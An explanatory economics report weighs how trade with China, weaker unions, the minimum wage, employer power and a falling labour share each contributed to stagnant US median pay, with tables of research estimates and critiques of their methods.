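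In 1995 Paul Krugman, a leading trade economist, asked whether trade was big enough to matter. Manufactured imports from developing countries were worth about 2 percent of GDP. Suppose that making them at home would have taken 3 percent of the country's high-school hours and 1 percent of its graduate hours, and that the exports that pay for them take 1 percent and 3 percent respectively. Trade then leaves the rest of the economy with 2 percent more high-school labour and 2 percent less graduate labour, so their ratio changes by about 4 percent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, is 1.5, graduates' relative pay rises by 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 percent. Krugman's own estimate was also a few percent. Among American men, graduates' pay rose by about 14 percent relative to high-school pay between 1973 and 1993.

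Robert Feenstra and Gordon Hanson noticed that offshoring undermines one of the arguments for blaming technology. If a jeans company sends its sewing abroad, graduates become a larger share of its American staff, and the clothing industry appears to be upgrading its workforce even if it has adopted no new technology. In 1999 they estimated that offshoring explained about 15 percent of the rise in the relative pay of nonproduction workers in manufacturing during the 1980s, and computers about 35 percent. Both shares were larger in some versions of the calculation.

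By 2000 most economists had settled on technology as the main cause of rising inequality. Adrian Wood, who had argued for a larger effect of trade, recalls in VoxEU's *The 1990s trade and wages debate in retrospect* that doubts about trade did more to settle the matter than direct evidence about technology. In the journal article of the same name, Wood (2018) concludes that the debate ended too early and that the evidence still doesn't support a firm figure for globalization's share of rising inequality.

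Krugman also reconsidered in a 2018 essay, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *delong vs krugman on globalization* (2018). He still thinks the mid-1990s estimates were about right for their time, but imports from developing countries then grew far more than he and others had expected. He also concedes, in a passage that appears in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, that economists had focused on broad classes such as blue-collar and white-collar workers. Owners and workers in the same industry usually take the same side in tariff disputes, which should have been a clue that trade affects people through the industry they work in.

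### Chinese imports and American towns

China supplied 0.7 percent of the manufactured goods that Americans bought in 1991, 2.0 percent in 2000 and 7.9 percent in 2007, according to *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025). The growth was uneven across industries. By 2007 more than 40 percent of America's imported luggage and toys came from China, so a town that made toys faced much more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft engines.

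Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, used local differences in exposure to Chinese imports to measure the damage in 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They calculated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries, as the dollar increase in Chinese imports per worker. To screen out the effect of American demand, they predicted that exposure using China's exports to eight other rich countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo later applied much the same method to robots.

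They found that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade had these effects on a zone, relative to others:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of working-age people with factory jobs | −0.60 points |
| Share with other jobs | −0.18 points (not clearly different from zero) |
| Share unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Share neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly pay | −0.76% |

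The employment rate of people who had never been to college fell by 1.11 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for everyone else. Roughly a tenth of those who lost work went onto federal disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die.

Pay fell outside the factories, but average pay inside them did not. Laid-off workers looked for jobs in shops and on building sites while those businesses were losing customers. Inside the factories, the lowest-paid workers probably lost their jobs first, which would have raised average pay among those who remained.

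Autor and colleagues estimate that China's growth eliminated about 1.5 million American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, accounting for 21 percent of the fall in the share of working-age people with such jobs. Counting all the growth in Chinese imports, including the part that American demand caused, raises that percentage to 44.

The effect on national pay was much smaller. Exposure rose by about $3,000 per worker over those 17 years. If the difference between zones carried over to the whole country, that rise lowered average weekly pay by about 2.3 percent, or 1.1 percent counting only the part that began in China. These figures leave out people who lost their jobs. By comparison, the gap between productivity and typical pay widened by about 10 points between 1995 and 2005 alone.

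### Did places or people recover?

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) showed that most workers displaced by Chinese competition had not moved to other industries or towns, though economists had expected them to do so within a few years. Chinese competition levelled off around 2010, but in 2019 employment rates and income per head were still lower in the areas exposed to it.

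The 2025 study follows individual workers through payroll and tax records from 2000 to 2019. The table compares the average zone with zones whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. The first three rows show changes since 2000 as a percentage of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
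| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019 the exposed zones had gained more jobs than other places. Their employment rate was still lower because their populations had grown faster than their job numbers, though the estimate of the difference was by then too imprecise to rule out zero. Fewer residents had left for jobs elsewhere, perhaps because they had family ties or housing had become cheaper. Young Hispanic Americans and immigrants took many of the new jobs, and graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net gain.

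The new jobs also paid less. More than half of the growth outside manufacturing was in health care and education, and much of the rest was in shops and restaurants. Of the net gain in jobs, 62 percent was in the lowest-earning third nationally and only 6 percent in the highest. In 2000, 84 percent of factory workers worked in industries that paid more than similar workers could expect elsewhere, compared with 39 percent of other workers, so people who lost factory jobs often lost that wage premium as well.

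People who worked in the factories in 2000 shared little of the recovery. In 2010, their employment rate was about 1 percentage point lower than that of factory workers in less exposed zones, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. But workers who had started in the lower two thirds of earners were less likely to have climbed into the top third. In the middle third, this was true even of those who had stayed in manufacturing. Retraining laid-off workers for the growing industries could have solved only part of the problem, because much of the decline in factory employment came from reduced hiring. Young white men without degrees, who would once have started in a factory, started in other jobs or didn't work.

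### Gains and losses that the comparisons miss

As with robots, comparing zones leaves out the gains that all of them share, in this case from cheaper goods. In 2021, Autor, Dorn and Hanson tried to add those gains back. Even with generous estimates of the savings to consumers, average real incomes fell in many commuting zones. SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, puts the losers at 6.3 percent of the American population. That is millions of people, but it implies that most Americans came out level or ahead. Hanson told the Brookings Institution, in an interview about *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, that nothing in the work contradicts the idea that free trade raises GDP.

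Looking only at import competition also leaves out exporters. Germany and Switzerland sold China a lot of machinery and lost fewer factory jobs than the United States and Britain, whose exports to China grew little. Japanese areas that competed with Chinese goods even gained jobs, helped by cheap imported parts. Feenstra and colleagues argued in 2019 that globalization on balance added American manufacturing jobs in the 2000s. Autor and his co-authors find this hard to reconcile with the loss of millions of those jobs during the decade. They also note that the American deficit in trade and investment income averaged 5 percent of GDP in those years, so export industries were not growing fast enough to absorb the workers displaced by imports.

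Losses can also cross zone boundaries. If a furniture town lays off workers, truckers and timber yards in the next zone lose business. Using that zone as the comparison then makes the effect of imports look smaller. *Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers* (2025) treats such spillovers as likely, although most earlier work assumed there were none.

The method also depends on why China did well in particular industries. *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2018) explains that it can work even if toy towns and aircraft towns differ in many ways, as long as China's gains in toys are unrelated to other troubles American toymakers faced. Autor, Dorn and Hanson checked whether the zones that later faced the most Chinese competition were already losing factory jobs in the 1970s or 1980s, and found little sign of it.

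Researchers usually compare zones that had the same share of manufacturing jobs in 1990. A newer paper, *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends* (2026), points out that this share already reflects the factory closures of the 1980s, so matching on it can hide an earlier decline in the exposed zones. The distortion mostly disappears when researchers use controls from 1980 instead. The individual estimates are imprecise, but eleven of twelve have the sign this problem would produce. This is a reason to lower the estimated effects of trade somewhat, but not to discard them, because the surge in Chinese imports after 2000 was so large and so concentrated.

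### Imports against machines

Autor, Dorn and Hanson included technology in the 2013 study by measuring how much each zone relied on routine jobs. Zones with more routine work lost more manufacturing jobs, about a quarter of a percentage point more for each extra point of routine employment. Adding this measure hardly changed the estimated effect of Chinese imports, so the import estimate was not picking up the effect of routine work. A separate measure of how easily firms could move a zone's jobs abroad had no clear effect.

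In 2015 the same three economists compared the effects of trade and technology from 1980 to 2007 and found that they affected largely different places. Commuting zones exposed to Chinese imports lost jobs overall, mostly in manufacturing and among people without a college education. Zones with a lot of routine work had no net job loss, but higher- and lower-paid jobs replaced middle-paid clerical and production jobs. The effect of trade grew after 2000, while the effect of computers shifted from factories to offices. This comparison covers jobs, however, and zones can differ in jobs without differing much in pay.

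Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of 500 groups of workers offers the closest comparison of how offshoring and automation affected pay. Tasks lost to offshoring alone explained about 12 percent of the changes in pay between groups, less than either robots or dedicated machinery did alone. Offshoring therefore had a smaller effect than automation, but not a negligible one. The two are hard to separate, because computers and cheap communications helped companies manage factories abroad, and some American manufacturers probably automated because of Chinese competition.

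Critics of the technology explanation give globalization more weight. Mishel and Bivens (2021), in *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, attribute 55 percent of the gap that opened between productivity and median pay from 1979 to 2017 to the combined effect of globalization, high unemployment and weaker unions. They think trade affects wages partly through bargaining power, since an employer who can move work abroad has less reason to grant a raise.

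### Too late for the worst years

Krugman (2017) dates the surge in world trade from about 1990 to just before the 2008 financial crisis. By 1990, typical American pay had already fallen from its 1978 peak. In 1991 low-income countries supplied only 9 percent of America's manufactured imports. Chinese competition, like industrial robots, therefore came too late to explain the worst years for pay.

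Typical pay was growing again between 1995 and 2005, when Chinese imports were rising fastest. The timing of the imports fits the gap between productivity and pay a little better. That gap widened quickly in the same decade and much more slowly after 2005, and China's share of American purchases stopped growing soon after that year. But the gap had widened even faster between 1979 and 1995.

The dollar was very strong in the early 1980s, and George Borjas and Valerie Ramey linked that decade's trade deficits to losses of well-paid jobs in industries such as cars and steel. Much of the competition came from Japan and Europe, where workers were not especially low-paid or less educated, so the argument that imports made by such workers lower the pay of similar workers in America hardly applies. The economist Brad DeLong argues in Equitable Growth's *Globalization* that trade put no downward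 pressure at all on less skilled pay in that way between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s. If imports hurt American pay in the 1980s, they probably did so by removing jobs that had paid unusually well.

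## How much did weaker unions, lower minimum wages and employer power contribute?

Many of the car and steel jobs that Americans lost in the 1980s had paid unusually well because unions had bargained for the wages. In that decade unions lost members rapidly, unemployment passed 10 percent, and Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices kept rising. These changes coincide with the worst years for pay more closely than robots or Chinese imports do, but most of the fall in typical pay had happened by early 1981. Weaker bargaining can better explain why pay did not recover afterwards than why it fell.

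### How bargaining affects pay

A union raises its members' pay mainly by threatening to strike. It also narrows pay differences among them, because its contracts set one rate for each kind of job and usually give lower-paid workers larger raises. Firms without a union may also pay more to keep their workers from organizing. If the unionized factories in a town pay machinists $25 an hour, a non-union factory that could hire them for $20 may offer $23. If the town's unions then collapse, the factory's owner can freeze the wage at $23 while inflation reduces its value, which lowers the real pay of machinists who never belonged to a union.

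A minimum wage can also affect the pay of people who earn more than the minimum. If it rises from $8 to $10, a shift leader on $10.50 earns only 50 cents more than the people she supervises, and her employer may have to give her a raise to keep her. Economists call these effects spillovers.

Unemployment and employer power matter when a worker asks for a raise and the boss refuses, because a worker with no other offers may have to stay for less than the work is worth.

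### The minimum wage and the lowest-paid

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, estimated what American wages would have been in 1988 if the minimum wage and unions had stayed as they were in 1979. For the minimum wage, they replaced the part of the 1988 wage distribution below the 1979 minimum with the same part of the 1979 distribution. For unions, they gave union members in the 1988 survey extra weight, so that unions covered the same share of each type of worker as in 1979. The table shows how much of the widening in pay gaps each change explains. A negative number means the change narrowed the gap.

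| Pay gap, 1979–88 | Lower minimum wage | Weaker unions |
|---|---|---|
| 50/10 gap, men | 66% | −26% |
| 50/10 gap, women | 62% | −4% |
| 90/50 gap, men | 0% | 34% |
| 90/50 gap, women | −3% | 17% |

The minimum wage affected only the lower half of the wage distribution. Weaker unions lowered the pay of men in the middle, which narrowed the gap between them and the lowest-paid men but widened the gap between them and the highest-paid.

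DiNardo and colleagues assumed that the minimum wage had no spillovers onto wages above it. In 1999 David Lee tried to measure these spillovers by comparing states, since a single federal minimum matters more in low-wage Mississippi than in Texas. He concluded that the fall in the real minimum wage explained almost all of the rise in the 50/10 gap between 1979 and 1989.

Lee's method was flawed because it measured both low pay and the minimum wage relative to each state's median. If a survey puts a state's median at $10.50 when it is really $10, the minimum wage and the pay of the lowest earners both look lower relative to the median than they are, so the regression wrongly attributes the link between them to the minimum wage. *The Contribution of the Minimum Wage to U.S. Wage Inequality* (Autor, Manning and Smith, 2016) corrected the problem by using changes in state minimum wage laws. The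 first version, from 2010, found effects that were typically less than half the size of earlier estimates, and almost no effect for men. Autor, Manning and Smith also could not rule out that the spillovers came from misreporting. A worker who earns a minimum wage of $7.25 but reports $7.50 appears to have had their pay raised by a spillover.

Daniel Haanwinckel (2025) shows in *Does regional variation in wage levels identify the effects* that comparing regions under a national minimum wage can give badly wrong estimates of its effects, even without survey errors. The method assumes that the minimum does not move the median wage, and that pay would be spread about as widely in poor regions as in rich ones if there were no minimum. Small departures from these assumptions can cause large errors, and in one of his examples the estimated effect has the wrong sign. He concludes from simulated economies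 and Brazil's experience since 1995 that serious bias may be normal. The correction by Autor, Manning and Smith can help, but only where regions set different minimums. Few American states did so in the 1980s, so regional comparisons are least reliable for the decade in which the minimum wage fell most.

Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, estimated the effect of the minimum wage from the shape of the wage distribution. Without a minimum, the number of people earning each wage should change smoothly as wages rise, so a sudden pile-up at the minimum and just above it probably comes from the law. They estimated that 37 percent of the workers who would otherwise have earned less than the minimum ended up above it in 1979–88. By 2000–17 the figure was 26 percent for women and 20 percent for men. These spillovers therefore shrank, which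 helps explain why Autor, Manning and Smith, who relied on later changes in state laws, found smaller ones than Lee. The decline in spillovers remains when Fortin and colleagues assume that half of all reported wages below the minimum are mistakes. They attribute two thirds of the growth in women's 50/10 gap between 1979 and 2017 to the minimum wage.

The direct effects of the minimum wage do not reach the median worker. Fortin and colleagues found that even in the 1980s, spillovers extended only to wages about 35 percent above the minimum. The minimum in 1979 was 46 percent of the median full-time wage, so the spillovers ended at about 62 percent of that median. Vogel's job ladder would carry the effect higher after some years. But on the direct evidence, the minimum wage explains a good deal about the pay of cleaners and cashiers and very little of the gap between productivity and median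 pay.

### Unions and the middle

Government surveys did not ask about union membership until 1973, when unions were already in decline. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) uses old opinion polls, mostly Gallup's, that asked roughly 980,000 people whether anyone in their household belonged to a union. From 1936 onwards, union households had incomes roughly 10 to 20 percent higher than comparable households. People in union households were less educated and more often nonwhite than other people in the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, but the two groups were much alike before the war and in recent decades. The premium barely changed as the membership did, which is evidence against the idea that unions merely recruited people who would have earned more anyway.

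Farber and colleagues used two government policies to test whether unions reduced inequality. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave workers a legal right to organize, and during the Second World War the National War Labor Board promoted unions at companies with defence contracts. States with more of the affected industries gained more union members, and their incomes became more equal. Defence production for the Korean War, when the government did not promote unions, had neither effect. This is strong evidence that unions reduced inequality in the 1940s. Farber and colleagues estimate that growing membership explains over a quarter of the fall in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, between 1936 and 1968, and that declining membership explains just over a tenth of the rise since then.

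That calculation leaves out non-union workers. Fortin and colleagues estimated the effect on them by comparing trends in the same industry in different states. The union share of workers fell faster in Michigan's factories than in South Carolina's, for example, so if unions had been holding up non-union pay, that pay should have done worse in Michigan. On average, a drop of one percentage point in the union share lowered non-union pay by 0.11 to 0.15 percent. Workers in the lower middle of the pay distribution lost most, and those above about the 80th percentile gained slightly.

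Counting these spillovers doubles the share of the growth in men's 90/50 gap between 1979 and 2017 that the decline of unions explains, from 20 to 40 percent. The effect on women's pay was much smaller, because union coverage fell by 21 percentage points among men and only 6 among women. Lemieux also used the model to estimate, as Mishel and Bivens report, that without the decline of unions the median wage in 2017 would have been 7.9 percent higher, and the men's median 11.6 percent higher. These effects are large compared with the small rise in men's median pay since 1979.

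The estimate for non-union workers is less secure. Michigan's factories may have had troubles of their own that weakened both the unions and everyone's pay. Fortin and colleagues answer that such troubles would not normally hurt middle earners and spare top earners, as the decline of unions did. They cite evidence that Chinese imports lowered men's pay about equally across most of the distribution. But the automation of routine work would also hurt the middle and spare the top. Fortin and colleagues also looked at new laws that weakened unions in Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin, but the results were too imprecise to settle the matter.

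### Did machines and imports break the unions?

Any pay that workers lost because unions declined can be blamed on technology or trade only to the extent that robots or imports caused the decline. Mishel and Bivens cite a calculation that the shrinking of manufacturing explains only 15 to 20 percent of the fall in union coverage. Unions also declined in supermarkets, hotels and construction, which faced little foreign competition.

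Unions declined even though many workers still wanted them. About a third of non-union workers said they would vote for a union in 1977 and 1995, and nearly half said so in 2017. Employers also resisted harder. Each year in the 1950s and 1960s, 1.0 to 1.2 percent of private-sector workers took part in an election on forming a union, compared with only 0.3 percent in the 1980s. In 2016 and 2017, unions or workers accused the employer of breaking federal law in 41.5 percent of election campaigns.

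The 15 to 20 percent figure covers only union jobs that disappeared along with the factories. A company that can credibly threaten to buy robots or move to Mexico may win concessions without doing either, and a count of lost jobs would not capture this effect.

Truck driving is a useful case because nobody had automated it by 2017 and domestic routes can't be moved overseas. Congress deregulated the industry around 1980, and unions lost most of their influence in it. In 2017 dollars, drivers of heavy trucks earned an average of $55,500 in 1979 and $44,500 in 2017, according to a newspaper editorial that Mishel and Bivens quote. The drivers of 2017 may have differed from those of 1979, but it is hard to attribute a pay drop of about a fifth to computers.

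### Dividing up the gap

Mishel and Bivens tried to attribute the whole gap between productivity and median pay to particular causes by estimating how much each had lowered the median wage by 2017. Between 1979 and 2017, net productivity grew by 56 percent and median compensation by 13 percent, a gap of 43 percentage points.

| Cause | Effect on median wage | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
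| High unemployment | 10.0% | Average unemployment of 6.3%, compared with a target of 5.5% |
| Weaker unions | 7.9% | Lemieux's estimate, including spillovers |
| Globalization | 5.6% | Estimates for workers without degrees |
| Big buyers squeezing suppliers | 3.4% | A study of publicly traded companies |
| Outsourcing within the country | 2.25% | An assumption that 15% of jobs moved to contractors who pay 15% less |
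| Non-compete contracts | 2.25% | Extrapolation from another study |
| Lost overtime rights and workers wrongly classed as contractors | 1.3% | Their own rough estimates |
| Minimum wage | 0% | Too low to affect the median |
| Automation since 1995 | 0% | Their judgement that the signs of automation weakened |

The three largest effects add up to 23.5 percent, which is 55 percent of the 43 percent gap. All the causes together add up to 32.7 percent, or 76 percent of the gap.

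The division mixes two bases, because the 43 points are a share of the 1979 wage and the effects are shares of the 2017 wage. Median compensation was $20.48 an hour in 1979, and growth of 56 percent would have brought it to $31.95. It reached only $23.15, so the median worker needed a raise of 38 percent to catch up with productivity. Measured against 38 percent instead of 43, the causes explain 86 percent of the gap, and nearly all of it if their effects compound. The shortfall of $8.80 an hour is also somewhat smaller than the $10 in the headline of EPI's *Workers would be earning $10 more per hour*.

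A better fit leaves almost no room for the causes that Mishel and Bivens name but don't measure, such as deregulation and employers who illegally underpay, so some of the effects they do measure are probably too large or overlap.

The effects of weaker unions and high unemployment almost certainly overlap. About 40 percent of the decline in unions between 1979 and 2017 took place by 1984, during and just after the deep recession that the Federal Reserve brought on to stop inflation. Its chairman, Paul Volcker, saw pressure on union wages as part of bringing inflation down. A steelworker who lost a union job in 1982 counts towards both causes, and a union factory that closed because of imports counts towards both weaker unions and globalization. Mishel and Bivens acknowledge some double counting between outsourcing and big buyers, but argue that unmeasured causes make up for it.

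The unemployment figure is the largest and depends most on its assumptions. Mishel and Bivens assume, based on earlier research, that each extra point of unemployment lowers yearly growth in the median wage by at least 0.4 points. Unemployment averaged 0.8 points above their target for 38 years, which gives an effect of about 12 percent (0.8 × 0.4 × 38). They reduce this to 10 percent because pay responded less to unemployment after 2008. A target of 5 percent would raise the estimate to 18.3 percent, and by the same arithmetic a target of 6 percent would lower it to about 4 percent. Nobody knows how low unemployment could have stayed without raising inflation, which was above 10 percent when the period began.

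The formula also implies that slightly lower unemployment makes pay grow faster permanently. That can't be right over four decades, since pay would eventually exceed what workers produce. But the evidence does support the direction of the effect. Pay rose in the late 1990s and again after 2014, when jobs were plentiful, and the same research finds larger gains for low-paid workers than for high-paid ones.

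The globalization figure matches the result of multiplying the local wage losses in *The China Syndrome* by about $8,000 of imports per worker from all low-wage countries. It therefore leaves out the savings that every place shared from cheaper goods. The zero for automation is not an estimate, and it covers only the years since 1995. Mishel and Bivens give no figure for 1979–95, when the gap widened fastest.

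### Did employers become more powerful?

Economists measure an employer's power over pay by how many workers leave when it pays less. If a 1 percent pay cut eventually costs a firm *e* percent of its workers, the most profitable wage in the textbook model is

wage = value of the worker's output × e ÷ (1 + e)

For a worker who produces $30 an hour, the wage is $24 if *e* is 4 and $15 if *e* is 1. Mishel and Bivens cite recent American studies that estimate wages fall short of what workers produce by 20 to 50 percent, the same range. Douglas Webber (2020) found an even lower *e* of 0.85 at the median firm, which implies that workers receive 46 percent of what they produce. If every firm paid that little, labour's share of income could not be above 46 percent, but its record low, in early 2026, was 54.1 percent. Either the estimate is too low or firms don't use all the power they have.

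Studies disagree on whether employer power has grown. Webber found that it had risen since the late 1990s. Langella and Manning (2020) found the same, and also that it fell in recoveries and rose when jobs were scarce. Bassier, Dube and Naidu found no trend between 2003 and 2012. None of these results covers the 1980s.

Employers would also gain power if fewer of them competed for the same workers. Most people look for work locally, and most live in places with many employers. Kevin Rinz (2018) found that industries had become more concentrated nationally but less concentrated locally, perhaps because one or two national restaurant chains had replaced regional ones that already dominated their areas. *Declining worker power and American economic performance* (Stansbury and Summers, 2020) found little evidence that employers had become more concentrated or that jobs had become harder to find.

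Mishel and Bivens therefore treat employer power as constant and argue that the restraints on it weakened. Constant employer power can't explain a change in wages by itself, but it can increase the effect of other changes, such as the collapse of a union. A factory whose union collapses can cut its machinists' pay if they have nowhere else to go, but it still has to match what other firms pay if many of them compete for machinists.

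In the 1980s, firms with 10,000 to 15,000 employees paid about 16 percent more than firms with 1,000 to 2,500. That premium had disappeared by 2007–13, probably in part because large companies had contracted out cleaning, security and catering. A janitor who was once on a large company's pay scale might now work for a cleaning firm that competes on price. According to figures that Mishel and Bivens cite, a UPS delivery driver employed under a union contract earned $23.10 an hour, while an independent contractor doing much the same work for FedEx earned $14.40.

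### Prices, profits and weaker workers

Firms can also gain at workers' expense by raising prices, which reduces what wages can buy. But a general rise in monopoly power should have increased both inflation and the unemployment rate needed to keep inflation steady. Over the decades before 2020, inflation slowed and that unemployment rate appeared to fall.

Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, offer an explanation that fits these facts better. They argue that unions weakened, the minimum wage lost value, shareholders pressed harder for profits and managers became more ruthless, so workers lost some of the rents they had been able to claim. Profits could then rise without higher prices, and employers could keep wages down even when unemployment was low. They found that weaker worker power went with lower pay and higher profit shares across individuals, industries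 and states.

*Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power* (VoxEU, 2020) compares the two explanations by industry. It finds that the industries where workers' rents fell most had the largest falls in the labour share and the largest gains in profitability. Falling rents explained much more than rising concentration did. Much of the fall in the labour share also took place in manufacturing, where foreign competition makes growing monopoly power unlikely.

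The industry test is less decisive than it looks. Rents, the pay workers get above what they could earn elsewhere, are part of the labour share, so when rents fall, the labour share tends to fall almost by definition. Concentration has no such automatic link to the labour share. Cheap imports also held prices down, so low inflation isn't by itself evidence that workers lost bargaining power. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that firms also remove rents when they replace their best-paid workers with machines, which requires no change in the law or in union strength. Many workers did lose this extra pay, but data on rents alone can't identify the cause.

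## Why did labour's share of income fall and top pay rise so fast?

When typical pay falls behind productivity, the difference goes either to owners of capital or to better-paid employees. In the United States, it went first to better-paid employees. Between the end of 1979 and the end of 2000, net productivity in the Economic Policy Institute's series grew by 29 percent and typical pay by only 5 percent. Labour's share of income barely moved, because a chief executive's salary is part of it just as a cleaner's wage is. Typical pay lost more ground relative to productivity in those two decades than it has since. Labour's share fell mainly after 2000, so a technology that explains the earlier shift towards better-paid employees need not explain that fall.

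### How far did labour's share fall?

Labour's share of income in the official series, which covers business outside farming, stayed at about 62 percent from 1950 to 2001 and fell to about 56 percent by 2014 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2016). After a small recovery, it reached a record low of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

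The other 47 percent did not all go to shareholders. *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (DiSalvo and York, 2026), a Tax Foundation article, breaks down each dollar of income the whole American economy generated in the second quarter of 2026.

| Where a dollar of gross income went | Cents |
|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rents | about 17 |
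| Income of the self-employed and partnerships | 6.7 |
| Depreciation | about 17 |
| Taxes on production, imports and profits | 9.8 |

Depreciation covers the replacement of worn-out buildings, machines and software, so nobody receives it as income. It matters more than it once did because companies have moved towards computers and software, which go out of date quickly. Excluding depreciation and taxes, workers' share of private income was 68.3 percent in 2026, compared with about 75 percent in the 1970s and 69 percent in the late 1940s. DiSalvo and York conclude that labour's share has risen and fallen back, and is not at an unprecedented low. That seems right, but people who complain of stagnant pay measure from the 1970s, when the share was at its peak.

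Self-employment income poses a different problem because it is partly pay and partly a return on investment. The bureau assumes that the self-employed pay themselves the average hourly compensation of employees and treats the rest as capital income. If a shopkeeper makes $80 an hour when employees average $40, the bureau counts half her income as capital's. DiSalvo and York estimate that this method raised capital's part of self-employment income from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half today. In the 1980s it even implied that the capital of the self-employed was losing money. *The Decline of the US Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the fall in the official series to this method. Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* puts the fall that remains after that paper's correction at a little over 4 percentage points by 2010–12.

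Government statisticians also changed how they treat software and other intellectual property. Suppose a company pays $60 in wages and $10 for software, and has $100 of income before subtracting the software. Under the old rules the software was a cost, so income was $90 and labour's share was 67 percent. Under the new rules the software is an investment, so income is $100 and labour's share is 60 percent. As spending on software has grown, so has the difference between the two methods. Koh and colleagues found that under the old rules the recent share is low but within its range over the past century.

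Measures of the whole economy also count the rent that homeowners would pay to live in their own homes as capital income, although most of these owners are workers. This rent makes up 3.6 cents of every dollar, and the official business series leaves it out.

Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, review these disputes and find fairly wide agreement that the American share is well below its level in the 1970s and 1980s by any measure. Three common measures show a fall of 6 to 8 percentage points.

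How much the fall in labour's share can explain depends heavily on how the share is measured. Since the end of 2000, typical pay has fallen a further 15 percent behind productivity. A drop in labour's share from 62 to 53 percent lowers workers' total pay by about the same proportion, so it could account for all of that widening. On DiSalvo and York's net measure, the drop since 2000 is about 7 percent, enough to account for roughly half. Fortune (2026) reports an Axios calculation that the falling share costs the average worker $12,000 a year. That figure is based on gross income, so it includes money spent on replacing equipment. It is also an average, and executives would have received a good part of the lost pay.

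### Cheaper machines

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013), Karabarbounis and Neiman blame the falling price of capital goods, especially computers. They found that labour's share fell most in the countries and industries where capital goods became cheaper fastest. The price of capital goods relative to other goods fell by about 25 percent worldwide, and they calculate that this explains about half of the global fall in labour's share of roughly 5 percentage points.

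How cheaper machines affect labour's share of income depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. In a hypothetical example, a firm spends $60 on labour and $40 on machines, and then machines become 40 percent cheaper relative to labour.

| | Elasticity of 1.25 | Elasticity of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used per hour of labour | +89% | +47% |
| Spending on machines per $60 of labour | $45 | $35 |
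| Labour's share | 57% | 63% |

Cheaper machines lower labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, and raise it if the elasticity is below 1. Above 1, firms buy so many more machines that they spend more on them in total. Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate 1.25, but they acknowledge in *Trends in Factor Shares*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that other estimates are generally below 1. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.6, though in their theory automation lowers labour's share directly, by taking over workers' tasks.

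In the United States, timing counts against the explanation that cheaper machines reduced labour's share. Capital goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, though more slowly, and labour's share was stable. American firms added hardware and software fastest in the late 1990s, before the share fell.

### Larger firms and higher markups

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, uses American census data on individual firms since 1982 to test a different explanation, the growth of "superstar" firms, which are the most productive in each industry. These firms spend a smaller share of their income on labour, partly because they can charge more than their products cost to make. If new technology or global markets help them win customers, the national labour share falls even if no firm cuts anybody's pay.

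Suppose superstar firms pay out 40 percent of their income to workers and other firms pay out 65 percent. Labour's share is 60 percent if superstar firms have a fifth of the market, and falls to 55 percent if they have two fifths.

Autor and colleagues found that most of the fall came from sales moving between firms, and that labour's share fell most in the industries where a few firms gained most ground. Those industries also had faster productivity growth and more patents, which suggests that the leading firms were innovating rather than simply escaping competition. Kehrig and Vincent, whom Grossman and Oberfield cite, found a slightly different pattern in American manufacturing between 1967 and 2012. Labour's share rose at the median plant, and the whole fall came from plants whose labour share dropped as they grew. In both studies most firms were not replacing labour with capital, which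 is hard to reconcile with cheap machines having a general effect.

*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) uses company accounts to estimate that the average American firm's markup over the cost of producing one more unit rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median markup did not change, so the increase came from the firms with the highest markups, which fits the superstar pattern.

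An increase that large implies too big a fall in labour's share. If nothing else about production changes, labour's share moves inversely with the ratio of price to cost. A rise in that ratio from 1.21 to 1.61 would cut a labour share of 62 percent to 47 percent, far below anything in the official series. James Traina found a much smaller rise in markups when he counted marketing and management among firms' running costs. Other researchers find opposite trends depending on whether they infer markups from labour or from materials. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2025) published a comment on the original estimate, and the original team has replied. In *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout maintain that markups rose, mostly because sales moved to firms that already had higher markups.

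### Imports

Elsby and colleagues found that labour's share fell most in manufacturing and trade, and that industries more exposed to imports between 1993 and 2010 had larger falls. They consider offshoring a leading potential explanation, since American companies moved the most labour-intensive parts of production abroad. They found limited support for the idea that machines replaced workers, and the evidence on unions was inconclusive.

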